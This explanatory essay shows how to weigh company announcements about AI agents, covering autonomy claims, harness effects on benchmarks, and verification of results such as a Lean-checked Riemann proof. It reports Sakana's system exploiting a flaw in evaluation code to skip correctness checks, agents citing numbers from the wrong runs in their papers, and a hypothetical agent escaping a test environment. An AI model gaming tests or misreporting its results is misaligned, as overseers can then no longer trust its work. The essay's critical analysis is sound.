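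Customers' experience was closer to that figure than to the video. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, gave Devin 20 tasks from their own work at the research lab Answer.AI. Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. Two of the three successes were the first two tasks they tried, so a review written at that point would have reported a 100% success rate.

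They also listed every task with its result and their reasons, so readers can dispute individual verdicts. For example, they counted some research on a chat program as a success although its sample code wasn't entirely right, and a security review as inconclusive because Devin found both real and imaginary flaws. With only 20 tasks, the true success rate could have been anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Agents have improved so much since then that these results are no guide to current agents, but the reporting is still a good example to follow.

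### "Companies publish only successes"

Cases like Devin's lead some readers to dismiss all company announcements. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Companies publish only successes.
2. A company that publishes only successes would make the same announcement whether its agent was good or bad.
3. An announcement that is equally likely either way is no evidence about the agent.
4. So company announcements are no evidence.

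Premise 3 is Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 1. Premise 2 is sometimes nearly true, as with the success picked from 500 attempts, but it assumes that a bad agent would eventually succeed within the company's budget. That assumption is clearly false for some results. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, posted a 130-digit number that divides RSA-260, a 260-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* points out that anyone can confirm this with a single division. Lucky guessing could not explain the result, because there are about 3 × 10^127 primes of that length.

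A check like this division verifies the factor, but not the agent's part in finding it. Lu at first offered no explanation beyond "good old paper and pencil", and the magazine reported that he had seemingly used no AI, despite conflicting reports from Devin. Cognition later credited software that Lu had developed and run with Devin.

Premise 1 does not always hold. OpenAI published its First Proof attempts, including a wrong one, and Cognition's SWE-bench score counted failures as well as successes. When a company releases a complete batch, readers don't have to worry about selection within it. They may still wonder whether the company would have released the batch if the results had been worse. A company can remove that doubt by committing to publish before it sees any results.

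The premises do support the narrower conclusion that a success is weak evidence of how well an agent usually performs if a poor agent could also have produced it after enough tries and the company doesn't say how it chose the result. Chan takes a similar view of benchmark scores. He finds that specific claims about scores are almost always correct and that a large lead is good evidence of a better model, but that differences in method or selective reporting can easily explain a small one.

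### Admissions that cost the company something

Companies sometimes publish results that make their products look worse, as OpenAI did with its agents' low success rate at writing code to serve models. People reasonably give more weight to statements against the speaker's interest. Suppose a company would publish an embarrassing failure rate 30% of the time if it were true, but only 1% of the time if the real rate were better. The likelihood ratio is then 30 to 1, far higher than for most boasts.

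This works only if the reader has correctly identified the company's interest, which a modest result can sometimes serve. Chan discusses OpenAI's test of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. The company divided the work into five stages and treated each as a separate experiment, so it used a stricter threshold for statistical significance. It reported no significant effect, but by Chan's account, adding the stages together would have shown one. Because this was a safety test, a finding that the model was of little help suited the company, even though it could look like modesty about the model's abilities.

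Alarming admissions are harder to judge because they can attract customers as well as frighten regulators. A company that announces its agent is dangerously good at breaking into computers is also telling firms with software to protect that the agent is good at finding flaws. The company may gain from the announcement even if the danger is modest. If it would make the announcement in 60% of cases when the danger is real and 40% when it is exaggerated, the announcement is only 1.5 times as likely when the danger is real, which makes it weak evidence of real danger.

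A company's alarming admission about its agents could serve as advertising and still be true. Companies also have reasons not to invent such claims, which can lead to lawsuits, regulation and lost contracts, and which outsiders might expose as false.

Readers can often judge an alarming admission better by considering its parts separately. For example, a company might report that its agent escaped from a test environment and that staff took three days to notice. The escape makes the agent look capable, so a reader should want traces or outside confirmation before believing that it was difficult. The delay makes the company look careless and does nothing for sales, so the company's word is better evidence for that part. Even then, one candid admission doesn't make the rest of the document reliable, since a company may be willing to confess a small fault if doing so makes readers trust a larger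 claim.

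## What people and surrounding software contributed

Companies often describe an agent's work as "autonomous" or done "without human intervention". This can be true while the agent is running and still leave out most of what people did. For example, Cognition changed Devin's Upwork job before the run began.

### Help before, during and after a run

"Autonomous" is easier to judge as a set of separate questions about who did what:

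| When | What people may do | How it can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Choose the problem | It may suit the agent unusually well |
| Before | Write the prompt | The prompt may contain the key idea |
| Before | Supply tests and tools | Good tests show the agent where it went wrong |
| During | Approve actions | A refusal steers the agent away from a mistake |
| During | Correct errors or suggest approaches | One remark may decide the outcome |
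| After | Pick the output | The public sees the best of several tries |
| After | Repair the result and write it up | The writer may fill gaps that the agent left |

"Without human intervention" normally covers only what happens during the run. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) is unusually exact about this. Its system, Aria, proved 4,257 lemmas (small statements that support larger proofs) in about 16 days. A person only had to start the run, and nobody inspected a goal, wrote a proof step or restarted it. Beforehand, people had designed one agent to draft proofs, another to repair them and a third to tidy them, along with a program to coordinate the work.

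Help can matter even when it contains no ideas. Suppose an agent solves a mathematics problem in 20% of independent attempts, and a person who can recognise a correct answer replies "wrong, try again" up to nine times. The chance of success rises from 20%, when the agent hands over its first answer, to 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

Several researchers have proposed scales of autonomy, but their highest levels differ. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reserves the highest of its six levels for systems that find important problems themselves and make discoveries with no human intervention. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) assigns its highest level to systems that work from a person's idea and plan, with the person checking in periodically and correcting the course. A company could therefore claim "the highest level of autonomy" for either kind of system.

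A single grade can also hide differences within one project. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the developers of an AI model graded the AI's role in their work on a five-level scale. Running experiments and deploying models reached level 4, where the AI works independently towards goals that people set, but designing the model's architecture was at level 2. They concluded that it is better to describe autonomy task by task.

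### Why "90% autonomous" needs a unit

A percentage means nothing until the company names the unit, even though it looks more precise than a grade. For example, an agent might spend 400 steps trying to prove a conjecture before a mathematician reads the trace for an hour and types "look for a counterexample instead". The agent then finds one, and the run ends after 1,000 steps, including the hint, and nine hours of agent time. The mathematician contributed 0.1% of the steps but 10% of the total hours.

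| Unit | The agent's part | "Autonomy" |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 999 of 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Hours of work | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Choices of overall approach | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Choices of the approach that worked | 0 of 1 | 0% |

All four figures are accurate, but none measures how much the hint mattered. To measure that, the company would have to run the agent with and without the hint. If the agent succeeded in 2 of 50 runs without the hint and 30 of 50 with it, the hint raised the success rate from 4% to 60%, and most of the successes depended on it.

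The percentage of steps completed without human involvement can also understate an agent's autonomy. If a person clicks "approve" at 300 of 1,000 steps and never refuses, the agent counts as only 70% autonomous, even though the clicks changed nothing.

In January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had proved a result on number 728 in a collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the problem's published wording was vague and that there was a question over whether a human observation had helped. Barreto replied that this was a misunderstanding, and #728 was recognised as the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved autonomously with no earlier solution known. He was probably right, but his word is weaker evidence than a complete trace would be.

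In a public wiki of AI work on these problems, mathematicians label human involvement as "significant" or "non-significant". By the counts in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), it was significant in about half of the entries, excluding literature searches and formalisation. The labels are useful, but a hint like the one above could get either label.

### Google DeepMind's grades and interaction cards

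The most detailed proposal for reporting such help in mathematics comes from Google DeepMind. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe the company's agent Aletheia, which drafts a proof, then checks and revises it until its own checker approves or it reaches a limit. They suggest grading each result separately for autonomy and mathematical significance, so that nobody mistakes an easy result found by an AI alone for a major one.

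The autonomy grades are H, C and A. H means that people produced the core mathematics and the AI helped with things like literature searches or routine proofs. C is a collaboration in which both made essential contributions. A means that the AI produced the core mathematics "without any essential human intervention". Significance runs from 0 to 4. Feng and colleagues placed their own results like this:

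| Significance | H: primarily human | C: collaboration | A: essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: negligible novelty | | | Three Erdős problems |
| 1: minor novelty | | | One Erdős problem |
| 2: publishable | Two papers | Two papers | One paper |
| 3: major advance | | | |
| 4: landmark | | | |

The two empty rows are a good sign, because a company that only wanted publicity could have left out the scale that makes its results look modest. November's Riemann proof would presumably rate a 4 for significance but perhaps only a C for autonomy, because Alpöge guided Claude's approach.

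Letter grades leave out a lot, so Feng and colleagues add "human-AI interaction cards", which list in order what each side did and link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for the paper graded A2, on constants called eigenweights, has six entries. A person asked Aletheia to compute the constants for one family of groups, then for a second and a third, and it did so correctly each time.

The card for one of the C2 papers shows a different division of labour, which a reader couldn't have learned from the letter C alone. The mathematicians asked for a difficult extension of an earlier result, Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas, and the mathematicians worked out the details with new and simpler proofs. This reverses the common assumption that the human provides the strategy and the machine fills in the steps.

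The cards also help readers interpret the company's publicity. On its website, Google DeepMind (2026) describes the eigenweights work as a research paper "generated by AI without any human intervention". Feng and colleagues say that the AI generated all the mathematical content, but people chose the questions and wrote the final paper, on the principle that only a human can be accountable for it. "Mathematics generated by AI" would have been a more accurate description.

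One weakness of the proposal is that the grade depends on what counts as "essential", and the people who judge that may benefit from the answer. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this incentive and add that mathematicians too can gain attention by overstating the AI's part in their work.

The grades also give little weight to human help after a run. The four Erdős solutions graded A came from a trial on 700 problems, in which Aletheia returned 212 answers that it considered potentially correct. Of the 200 that mathematicians could classify, 137 were fundamentally flawed, 50 were technically correct but didn't address the question Erdős had meant, and 13 did address it. An A is fair for how Aletheia found the solutions, but a user without a team of mathematicians would have had no easy way to tell which of the 212 answers were good, which is why the trial itself was only "semi-autonomous".

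### First Proof

The first round of First Proof, the challenge on which OpenAI published ten attempts, shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge how much humans helped. In *First Proof*, the organisers, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), posed ten questions from their own unpublished research. They had already proved each answer in about five pages or less, and they kept the proofs encrypted for eight days while anyone could try the questions. They wanted to learn how AI systems perform "on their own, without an expert in the loop". In their own tests, public models solved two of the ten questions, with one try at each and no follow-up. The organisers set these limits to keep the protocol clear, although they expected that a dialogue would produce better answers.

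OpenAI described its help quite openly, writing that it had run a model still in training with "limited human supervision". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising earlier. For some proofs, they asked it to expand or clarify parts after experts had commented, and they passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. The company admitted that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be.

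There was help during and after the runs, but readers can't tell how much it mattered. "Try the second strategy again" could be a trivial reminder or the hint that decides the outcome. The organisers had asked participants to share complete transcripts if they could. OpenAI instead added an appendix of prompts and examples meant to "simulate" its manual interactions, so readers can see the type of help but not what staff typed for each problem.

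Some critics went further. The mathematician Michael Harris, introducing a guest post by Kolda, *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, called OpenAI's human input "strictly against the rules" and quoted a Scientific American article that described such a rule. The organisers' papers don't really support this. The February paper contains no ban on human help, and Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) write in *First Proof Second Batch* that they did not enforce rules for how people should engage with the problems. OpenAI's method was a poor fit for the aim of the experiment, which is a less serious fault than breaking the rules.

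Google DeepMind ran Aletheia without human intervention. Feng and colleagues report that they pasted in the problems verbatim and filtered the answers with a prompt fixed in advance, once with each of two base models. A majority of the experts they consulted judged six of the ten problems solved, though two of the seven who assessed problem 8 disagreed.

However, six is a "best of two" score. One run solved four problems and the other solved five, and where their answers differed, the experts had to grade them to determine which to keep. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) quotes the claim of "absolutely no human intervention", which can be true of both runs. But someone with one run and no experts should expect four or five correct answers, plus one or two wrong ones.

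Between them, the two companies solved perhaps eight problems, while the public had solved three. Howlett writes that the gap could be due to better unreleased models, better harnesses, or undisclosed input from mathematicians. Nobody outside the companies could tell which of these explained it. Abouzaid responded that the organisers would have to run any non-public model themselves, "because otherwise, it's not clear what we're testing".

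In the second round, in May and June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves and allowed only public models and harnesses built on them. Each system received ten new problems in a single batch and had 24 hours to answer, with no further interaction. About 30 mathematicians then graded the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. Abouzaid and colleagues describe autonomy as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second. The organisers reported the few things people still did around the runs, such as fixing small formatting errors and repeating one problem for ChatGPT.

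The four entrants were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and harnesses from three academic teams. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best result was six or seven problems "basically right". Two of the harnesses relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so comparing them with the plain model gives some evidence about what a harness adds. On a problem in probability, the referees rejected plain ChatGPT's answer, which cost $16. They accepted, subject to minor revisions, a $712 answer from a harness by a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. A harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, produced a $637 proof of the same problem that rested on a false claim.

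With one run per system, luck could explain any single difference. But Abouzaid and colleagues conclude from the whole round that a harness can improve the mathematics at a substantial cost. Running all ten problems cost $117 with plain ChatGPT and $4,799 with the Los Angeles harness, 41 times as much.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists unclear human guidance among the weaknesses of recent AI demonstrations in mathematics. Its benchmark gives every model the same 68 unsolved Erdős problems and the same budget, with no human help.

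### Anthropic's C compiler

In software, people often help by building the environment agents work in. For example, Nicholas Carlini explains his own part in detail in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He describes 16 agents working at once on shared code for two weeks. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines, for just under $20,000 in model usage. The agents had no internet access, and each chose its own next task.

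Carlini says the agents worked "without active human intervention" and that most of his effort went into designing their environment, including the tests and feedback that let them work out what to do without him. He looked for high-quality test suites, wrote programs to check the compiler's output, watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so he built a system that tested each change and enforced stricter rules.

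Carlini's most important contribution probably came when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent had worked on a different failing test. The kernel was one enormous task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini's solution was a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in the files built with Claude's compiler, and the agents could narrow it down. This let each agent work on a different bug.

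Whether this counts as an intervention again depends on the unit. If a run is one session, there may have been 2,000 runs without any intervention, because Carlini changed the tests and not the agents' code. If a run is the whole two-week project, he intervened several times, at least once when the agents were stuck. So "without active human intervention" describes the sessions reasonably well but the project poorly. The $20,000 figure also excludes the cost of his time.

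The model also mattered. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier versions of Claude. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but Opus 4.6 was the first whose compiler could compile large real programs.

He was equally frank about the product's limits:

- It can't produce compact enough code for the first stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so it calls GCC for that stage. On two other types of processor it compiles everything itself.
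- Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and the demonstration video used GCC's.
- It builds many projects but not all, so it can't yet replace a normal compiler.
- The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults and mostly failed, which suggests he had reached the limit of what the model could do in this harness. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and called it "a competent textbook implementation" (quoted by Willison). That is high praise for two weeks of work by agents, but the compiler is still far from being a product that could compete with GCC.

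### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Even when nobody helps, the harness can change a score greatly. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores reflect how few actions a system needs compared with people. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9% in its opening. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

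The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. In that harness, only the notes the model writes carry over from one move to the next. The higher score comes from a "Provider Adapter", which uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses a long history, a process called compaction.

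Each headline figure is also the best score from six settings for how much the model reasons. The two harnesses scored 62.7% and 98.6% at the maximum setting, a gap of 36 percentage points, and 17.5% and 98.0% at the low setting, a gap of about 80. The effect of the harness therefore varies with the reasoning setting, even for one model on one benchmark. The better harness also cost less, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% score compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% score.

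OpenAI had argued in July that this sort of harness is ordinary engineering. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. The model had to work out the game again each turn from only its past moves and brief notes, and it lost the oldest of these as the record grew. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ChatGPT and Codex already work this way, so in OpenAI's view the official harness tests the model under conditions that few customers would encounter.

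ARC Prize replied, The Decoder reports, that a standard set-up without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. It also thinks a truly general intelligence should be able to manage with the minimal harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the critical view that the software around the model achieved the 99.9% credited to the model.

That title overstates the case. If the harness alone were responsible, a weaker model with similar memory features should have done about as well:

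| | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two models played different sets of games, so the comparison is rough, but both the model and the harness clearly made a large difference. Changing both raised the score from 13.3% to 99.9%, and there is no unique way to divide the credit between them. Changing the harness first adds 25 points, and then changing the model adds 62. In the opposite order, the model adds 49 points and the harness 37.

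The contents of a harness matter more than who wrote it. According to ARC Prize, the Provider Adapter only helps the model keep track of its own work and supplies no knowledge of the games. ARC Prize also tried PRO-LONG, a harness that let Astra write and run its own programs, such as a maze solver. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, partly because the people in its tests had no such tools. If an engineer had studied the games and written strategies into the harness, that would be human help before the run, and a high score would be weak evidence of how well the agent copes with unfamiliar games.

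Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's own harness, against an official score of 30.16%. The two figures may come from different games, and the company is advertising the harness. The main thing to find out is whether the harness contains anything specific to puzzle games. If it doesn't, the result would suggest that the standard harness understates what other companies' models can do as well.

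Which score to use depends on the reader's purpose. The higher score is more useful to someone who plans to use Astra through OpenAI's products, provided those products include the same memory features. Someone comparing models from several companies needs scores from the same harness, or from each company's best harness, so Astra's 99.9% isn't comparable with a rival's standard score. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with clear labels. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a score of 100% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and stated in the same sentence that this had needed a special test set-up.

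## How the result was checked

A puzzle game like those in ARC-AGI-3 registers at once whether the player has won. Most results that companies announce need a separate verifier, and some verifiers miss far more errors than others.

### A ranking of verifiers

The table runs from the verifier that usually misses least to the one that usually misses most.

| Verifier | What it can miss | Who usually runs it | How the agent could influence it | Whether outsiders can repeat it |
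|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | A formal statement that differs from the theorem in the headline | The company, then anyone | Through a bug in the checker | Yes, with the files and a big enough computer |
| Physical experiment | Measurement errors, luck, a different cause | A laboratory | By selecting or processing the data | Yes, slowly and at some expense |
| Executable test | Whatever nobody wrote a test for | The company, often through the agent | By reading or changing the tests | Yes, if the company publishes the code and tests |
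| Expert judgement | Subtle errors, especially in long work | People chosen by the company or a journal | By writing persuasively | Partly, since other experts may disagree |
| Another model | Errors that both models tend to make | Usually the company | By writing what the judge rewards | Yes, though the verdict may change |
| The agent's own report | Anything the agent got wrong or left out | The agent | Completely | Only by checking the trace or redoing the work |

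This order is a rule of thumb, and it assumes that people carry out each check well. A week-long review of a program by a specialist is a better check than a suite of three tests. The order also depends on the question, because a proof checker can't measure whether a theorem is interesting. Some checks combine two rows. When a software maker confirms a security flaw, for instance, its engineers use their judgement but usually also run a working demonstration of the flaw.

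Who ran a check matters less if others can easily repeat it. Outsiders would soon expose a company that misreported a proof check, but they have little way to verify the verdict of a private panel that the company chose and paid.

Physical experiments rank high as checks because an agent's claims can't change a measurement. If an agent proposes a new battery material, a laboratory can build the battery and measure whether it holds its charge. But if the agent also decided which of 40 test cells to leave out of the average, the published figure isn't fully independent of the agent.

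### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). An announcement alone would therefore have deserved little belief, even coming from a serious number theorist like Levent Alpöge. He didn't publish a paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), which would take a referee reading 50 pages a day nearly 14 years.

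Alpöge instead released about 17 million lines of Lean. That is roughly seven times the size of Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that more than 700 people have built since 2017.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. Such checking used to take so much work that few results received it. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work and half a million lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days. A reader can now reasonably ask a company for a formal proof, which would have been unrealistic two years ago.

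Lean keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof, and it treats a step written by Claude exactly like one written by a famous mathematician. Nobody has to trust the author, but people do have to check what surrounds the kernel. Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions for this purpose in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

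1. Does the statement in Lean match the theorem as mathematicians understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a different one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The day after the release, volunteers answered yes to all four in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

#### The statement

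Buzzard illustrates the danger with two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement as written is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles, although no proof of it would. The reverse mistake would be worse for readers, because an agent could prove a statement that was accidentally too easy and the kernel would accept the proof.

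This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a short statement of it that experts had vetted. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Other theorems are much harder to state. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

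This question also matters for the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October, because a paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main theorem. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper, which is impressive but isn't the headline result. OpenAI published the code alongside the papers and never claimed otherwise. None of the three manuscripts it withdrew over a sign error had Lean code. In mid-November, people had not yet done the remaining checks for many of the papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect those checks to fail.

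#### Compiling the code

A proof of this size is hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. That was reasonable, but it meant the outside check ran on equipment from the company being checked. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file, so the result didn't depend on any one machine.

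#### Proving the right theorem

Lean allows its users to assume things without proof. A dishonest file could assume the Riemann hypothesis and then "prove" it in one line, and the code would compile. Checkers therefore have Lean list every assumption behind a theorem. For Alpöge's proof, the list contained only the three standard axioms that mathematicians using Lean routinely accept. The volunteers also wrote a separate file that contained the Mathlib statement and none of Alpöge's code. Two independent programs confirmed that this statement matched the theorem he had proved.

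#### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is itself software, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding its bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike in these discoveries. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug because that was easier than writing the proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had never seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to.

The usual protection against a bug in a checker is to use several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner had just built a checker called con-leche that comes with a formal proof, relative to ordinary set theory, that it can't accept a false result. It accepted the Riemann proof, as did Lean's kernel and several other checkers. The volunteers ran these checks on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the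 original files could not interfere.

#### Who ran the checks

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his results within hours of the announcement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the unfinished checks as well as the successful ones. Older versions of two checkers had "declined" the proof because they didn't support one of its constructions. Sutherland made clear that this was not a rejection, and a newer version of one of them, con-leche, accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes. The distinction between unfinished and successful checks is worth looking for in other announcements, because "the checker found no error" could also describe a check that never finished.

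Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*), at the University of Waterloo, compiled all 175,187 files and reran them through Lean's kernel without errors. His checks and Sutherland's also covered the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, while the communities' certificate covers only the original hypothesis.

Both men ran their checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic's agent helped to check a proof that Anthropic's AI had helped to find. Claude's job was to run checkers that other people had written. Relying on its opinion of the proof would have been a serious weakness. Sutherland published the exported proof and the exact commands, so anyone who has a computer with roughly 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check without Claude.

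On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, down from 17 million, and a 300,000-line edition meant to be easier to read. Rubinstein confirmed that the theorem statements were identical and that six checkers accepted the shorter edition. The shorter edition reworks the same argument, so it isn't a second, independent proof, but mathematicians have a much better chance of studying it than the original.

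#### What Lean leaves open

The proof is correct, but hardly anyone can yet explain why it works. Rubinstein has started writing a guide for human readers, with help from three companies' AI systems. Its second draft, 265 pages long, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions but doesn't fully prove any of them. The Lean code covers what the guide leaves out, so the proof doesn't have these gaps.

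The Lean files also don't show who had which idea, and could have been exactly the same if either Alpöge or Claude had done all the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that he guided the work to the right setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline, which Claude drafted for him, starts with a result that OpenAI published on 6 October and ends on 16 November. There is no obvious reason to doubt this account, but it rests on that timeline and Alpöge's word.

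The amount of Anthropic's computing that Alpöge used is also unknown, which matters to any mathematician who hopes to work in the same way. *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on the blog Grey Enlightenment, noted on the day of the announcement that he had not disclosed it.

A single proof can't show how often the method would succeed. Anthropic could have measured this by giving fresh copies of Claude the same starting ideas and counting how many found a proof. The experiment is harder now that the answer is public, because future models will probably learn it in training.

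### Tests and running code

Cursor's browser, FastRender, had no comparable certificate. Neither the chief executive's post nor the company's blog named a version that an outsider could build, so critics had only the public code to test. One critic, embedding-shapes, asked only that the browser compile and display a trivial web page, but could not find a version that compiled among the latest hundred.

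Lin, the engineer in charge, later gave Willison a good explanation. He had let the agents add small errors because requiring every version to compile would have held up the other agents. Agents soon fixed each error while new ones appeared elsewhere, which he described as "a stable rate of errors". The project had nearly 30,000 versions, and at the peak the agents produced thousands an hour. A hundred versions are about 0.3% of the total, or six minutes of work at 1,000 an hour. The failed builds were a fair criticism of what Cursor had published, but weak evidence for the critic's further suspicion that the browser had never compiled.

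embedding-shapes also guessed that the agents had never run the compiler. That was probably wrong. Lin called compilation an important source of feedback, and a log visible in his interview shows agents running a compile check, although it comes from a session after the criticism. The agents also took screenshots of the pages they displayed and compared them with reference images.

These checks were limited because one of the agents had switched JavaScript off while others were still building that part of the browser. This was sensible engineering, but a page could look right in a demonstration even though much of the modern web would not have worked.

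Cursor could have avoided most of the argument by publishing one working version with build instructions from the start.

#### When the agent can reach the test

A test is much less reliable if the agent can benefit from flaws in the test. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used AI models to rewrite small programs for Nvidia's graphics chips so that they ran faster. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found that some of the new programs didn't do the required calculation, and one programmer measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a gain. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

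The system cheated without being told to. It produced many candidate programs and kept those that scored well, and a program that skips the calculation scores very well on speed. The more candidates such a system tries, the more likely it is to find a fault in the test. The usual remedy is a second test that the system has no access to while it works. Readers can also be suspicious of extreme gains in code that experts have spent years making faster.

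#### When passing the tests is not enough

Code can pass fair tests and still be unusable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench, the benchmark on which Cognition had tested Devin. It asked maintainers of some of the projects to review solutions that had passed the automated tests. In results published in March 2026, METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. An agent that scored 60% on the tests might therefore have produced acceptable code for only about 30% of the problems.

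Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and adjusted its estimate for how often the reviewers rejected these. The agents tested dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figure is out of date for current agents. The agents tested also had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments, as a human programmer normally would, so the study is better evidence about the test scores than about what an agent could achieve with feedback.

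### Research papers written by agents

When an agent runs experiments and writes a paper about them, the paper is the agent's own report, however professional it looks. Checking it means comparing it with the files the agent left behind.

In Kim and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. An AI judge checked each of the 135 submissions for integrity before anyone considered its scientific merit, and only 21 (16%) passed. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026) adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, but that no submission met all of the experts' requirements.

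To test whether the agents behind the other 114 papers had invented their results, *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did exist in the agent's files, but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. For example, an agent might report 91% accuracy for its new method when the 91% belonged to a different dataset. Signs of outright cheating, such as code that simply printed a chosen answer, were very rare.

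This doesn't fully agree with the benchmark's creators, who attributed most of the failures to work the agents never did or to numbers that contradicted the evidence. The accounts partly overlap, because a number from the wrong run contradicts the evidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced only numbers, and an agent can claim in words to have done an experiment it never ran.

A misattributed number can mislead a reader as badly as an invented one if the conclusion depends on it, and it is harder to detect. A program that only checks whether the reported value appears somewhere in the agent's files accepts between 87% and 95% of misattributed numbers. A company that says it found every number in the logs has therefore done a fairly weak check, and it still needs to show which run produced each one.

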